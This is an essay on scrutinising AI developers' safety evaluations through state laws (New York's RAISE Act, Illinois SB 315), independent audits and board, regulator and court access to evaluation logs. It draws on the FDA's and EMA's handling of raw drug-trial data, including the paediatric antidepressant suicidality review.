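The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests and results detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the procedure. After negotiations with the governor, provisions modelled on California's replaced much of the bill. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The shorter deadline will get information to the state sooner, although a company may still understand an incident poorly after three days.

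Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The main weakness of the voluntary assessments that METR and others have carried out is that a company can decline them, and the Illinois requirement could correct this.

How much the audits achieve will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already plans to commission a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own policy, and says this review will cover procedure, not substantive outcomes. Such a reviewer could confirm that the board received every Risk Report promptly without reading any transcripts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and choose their own methods, instead of just validating the company's approach. An auditor with that freedom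 could choose a sample of runs and regrade it.

### What medicines regulators read

Medicines regulators have faced the same choice for decades. A company that wants to sell a drug tests it on patients, analyses the results and argues in a report that the drug is safe and effective. The regulator can study the company's analysis or redo it from the data on each patient.

Drug companies applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) send it trial data patient by patient in standard electronic formats. The FDA's own statisticians can then check the company's figures, change the assumptions and look for effects the company did not report. Drug companies have helped fund the reviewers through fees since 1992.

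The FDA's review of antidepressants for children shows how a regulator can use underlying records when classification is in dispute. In 2003 its staff noticed that the maker of paroxetine had filed suicidal behaviour under "emotional lability", together with much milder events such as crying, so readers could not tell from the total how many events were suicidal. The FDA collected written descriptions of possible suicidal events from trials of several antidepressants and had specialists at Columbia University reclassify them without knowing which patients had taken the drug.

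The FDA then combined 24 trials of nine drugs, involving more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. Nobody in the trials had died by suicide. In October 2004 the FDA ordered that the drugs carry its most prominent warning.

Those descriptions are more like evaluation transcripts than a table of blood pressures is. Someone had to read each one and decide how to classify it, just as someone has to decide whether a blocked refund is a violation. The companies' tables showed that decision only as a label, and the regulator could revisit it only because it could get the underlying text.

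The European Medicines Agency has relied mainly on drug companies' own analyses. Specialists from national authorities study a company's reports and send it questions, and the company runs any further calculations. This approach needs fewer statisticians, but a reviewer must suspect a problem before she can ask the right question about it.

In September 2022 the agency began a pilot in which it would receive patient-level data for about ten applications and analyse them itself or through contractors. It hoped that reviewers would understand the evidence better and send companies fewer questions. Because participation was voluntary, companies with untidy data or something to hide had good reason to stay out. The pilot is therefore a better test of whether raw data saves time than of how often it reveals a misleading analysis.

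The case for raw data is less clear for AI than for drugs because AI tests are less standardised. A drug trial follows a plan that fixes the main outcome in advance, and its data arrive in standard tables, whereas AI companies record tests in different formats and change the tests every few months. Regulators would need to agree on a standard format before their staff could reanalyse evaluation logs as routinely as the FDA reanalyses trial data.

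### Where each of them can find a second reader

Directors have the easiest access to evaluation records because they are part of the company. A Delaware director has a broad right to see company records that she needs for her job, and the board can tell management to open a log to a specialist the board chooses. The airline's director therefore needs only a short summary of the log in her board papers, including the bad news, rather than 40 transcripts. She also needs a second reader whom the managers proposing the launch did not pick. If she waits for management to offer one, she may get reports like those Boeing's directors received.

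A regulator has no rival team to question the company's file. It needs at least part of the raw record, because its staff may be the only people without a stake in the launch who ever look at it. But sending transcripts to an office with nobody to read them could do harm, since the company could later say it had disclosed everything. The FDA was able to reopen the question of "emotional lability" because its staff recognised the problem and it could hire outside specialists to reclassify the events. The AI Office may gain more from hiring a few more people who can read transcripts than from requiring another category of document.

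A court can start with less information than a board or regulator because each party has a reason to attack the other's evidence. The judge must ensure that the opposing party gets the evaluation log, and can then let each side's expert explain where they disagree. This fails when one side can't afford an expert or, like Seema Misra in the Horizon case, can't get the data.
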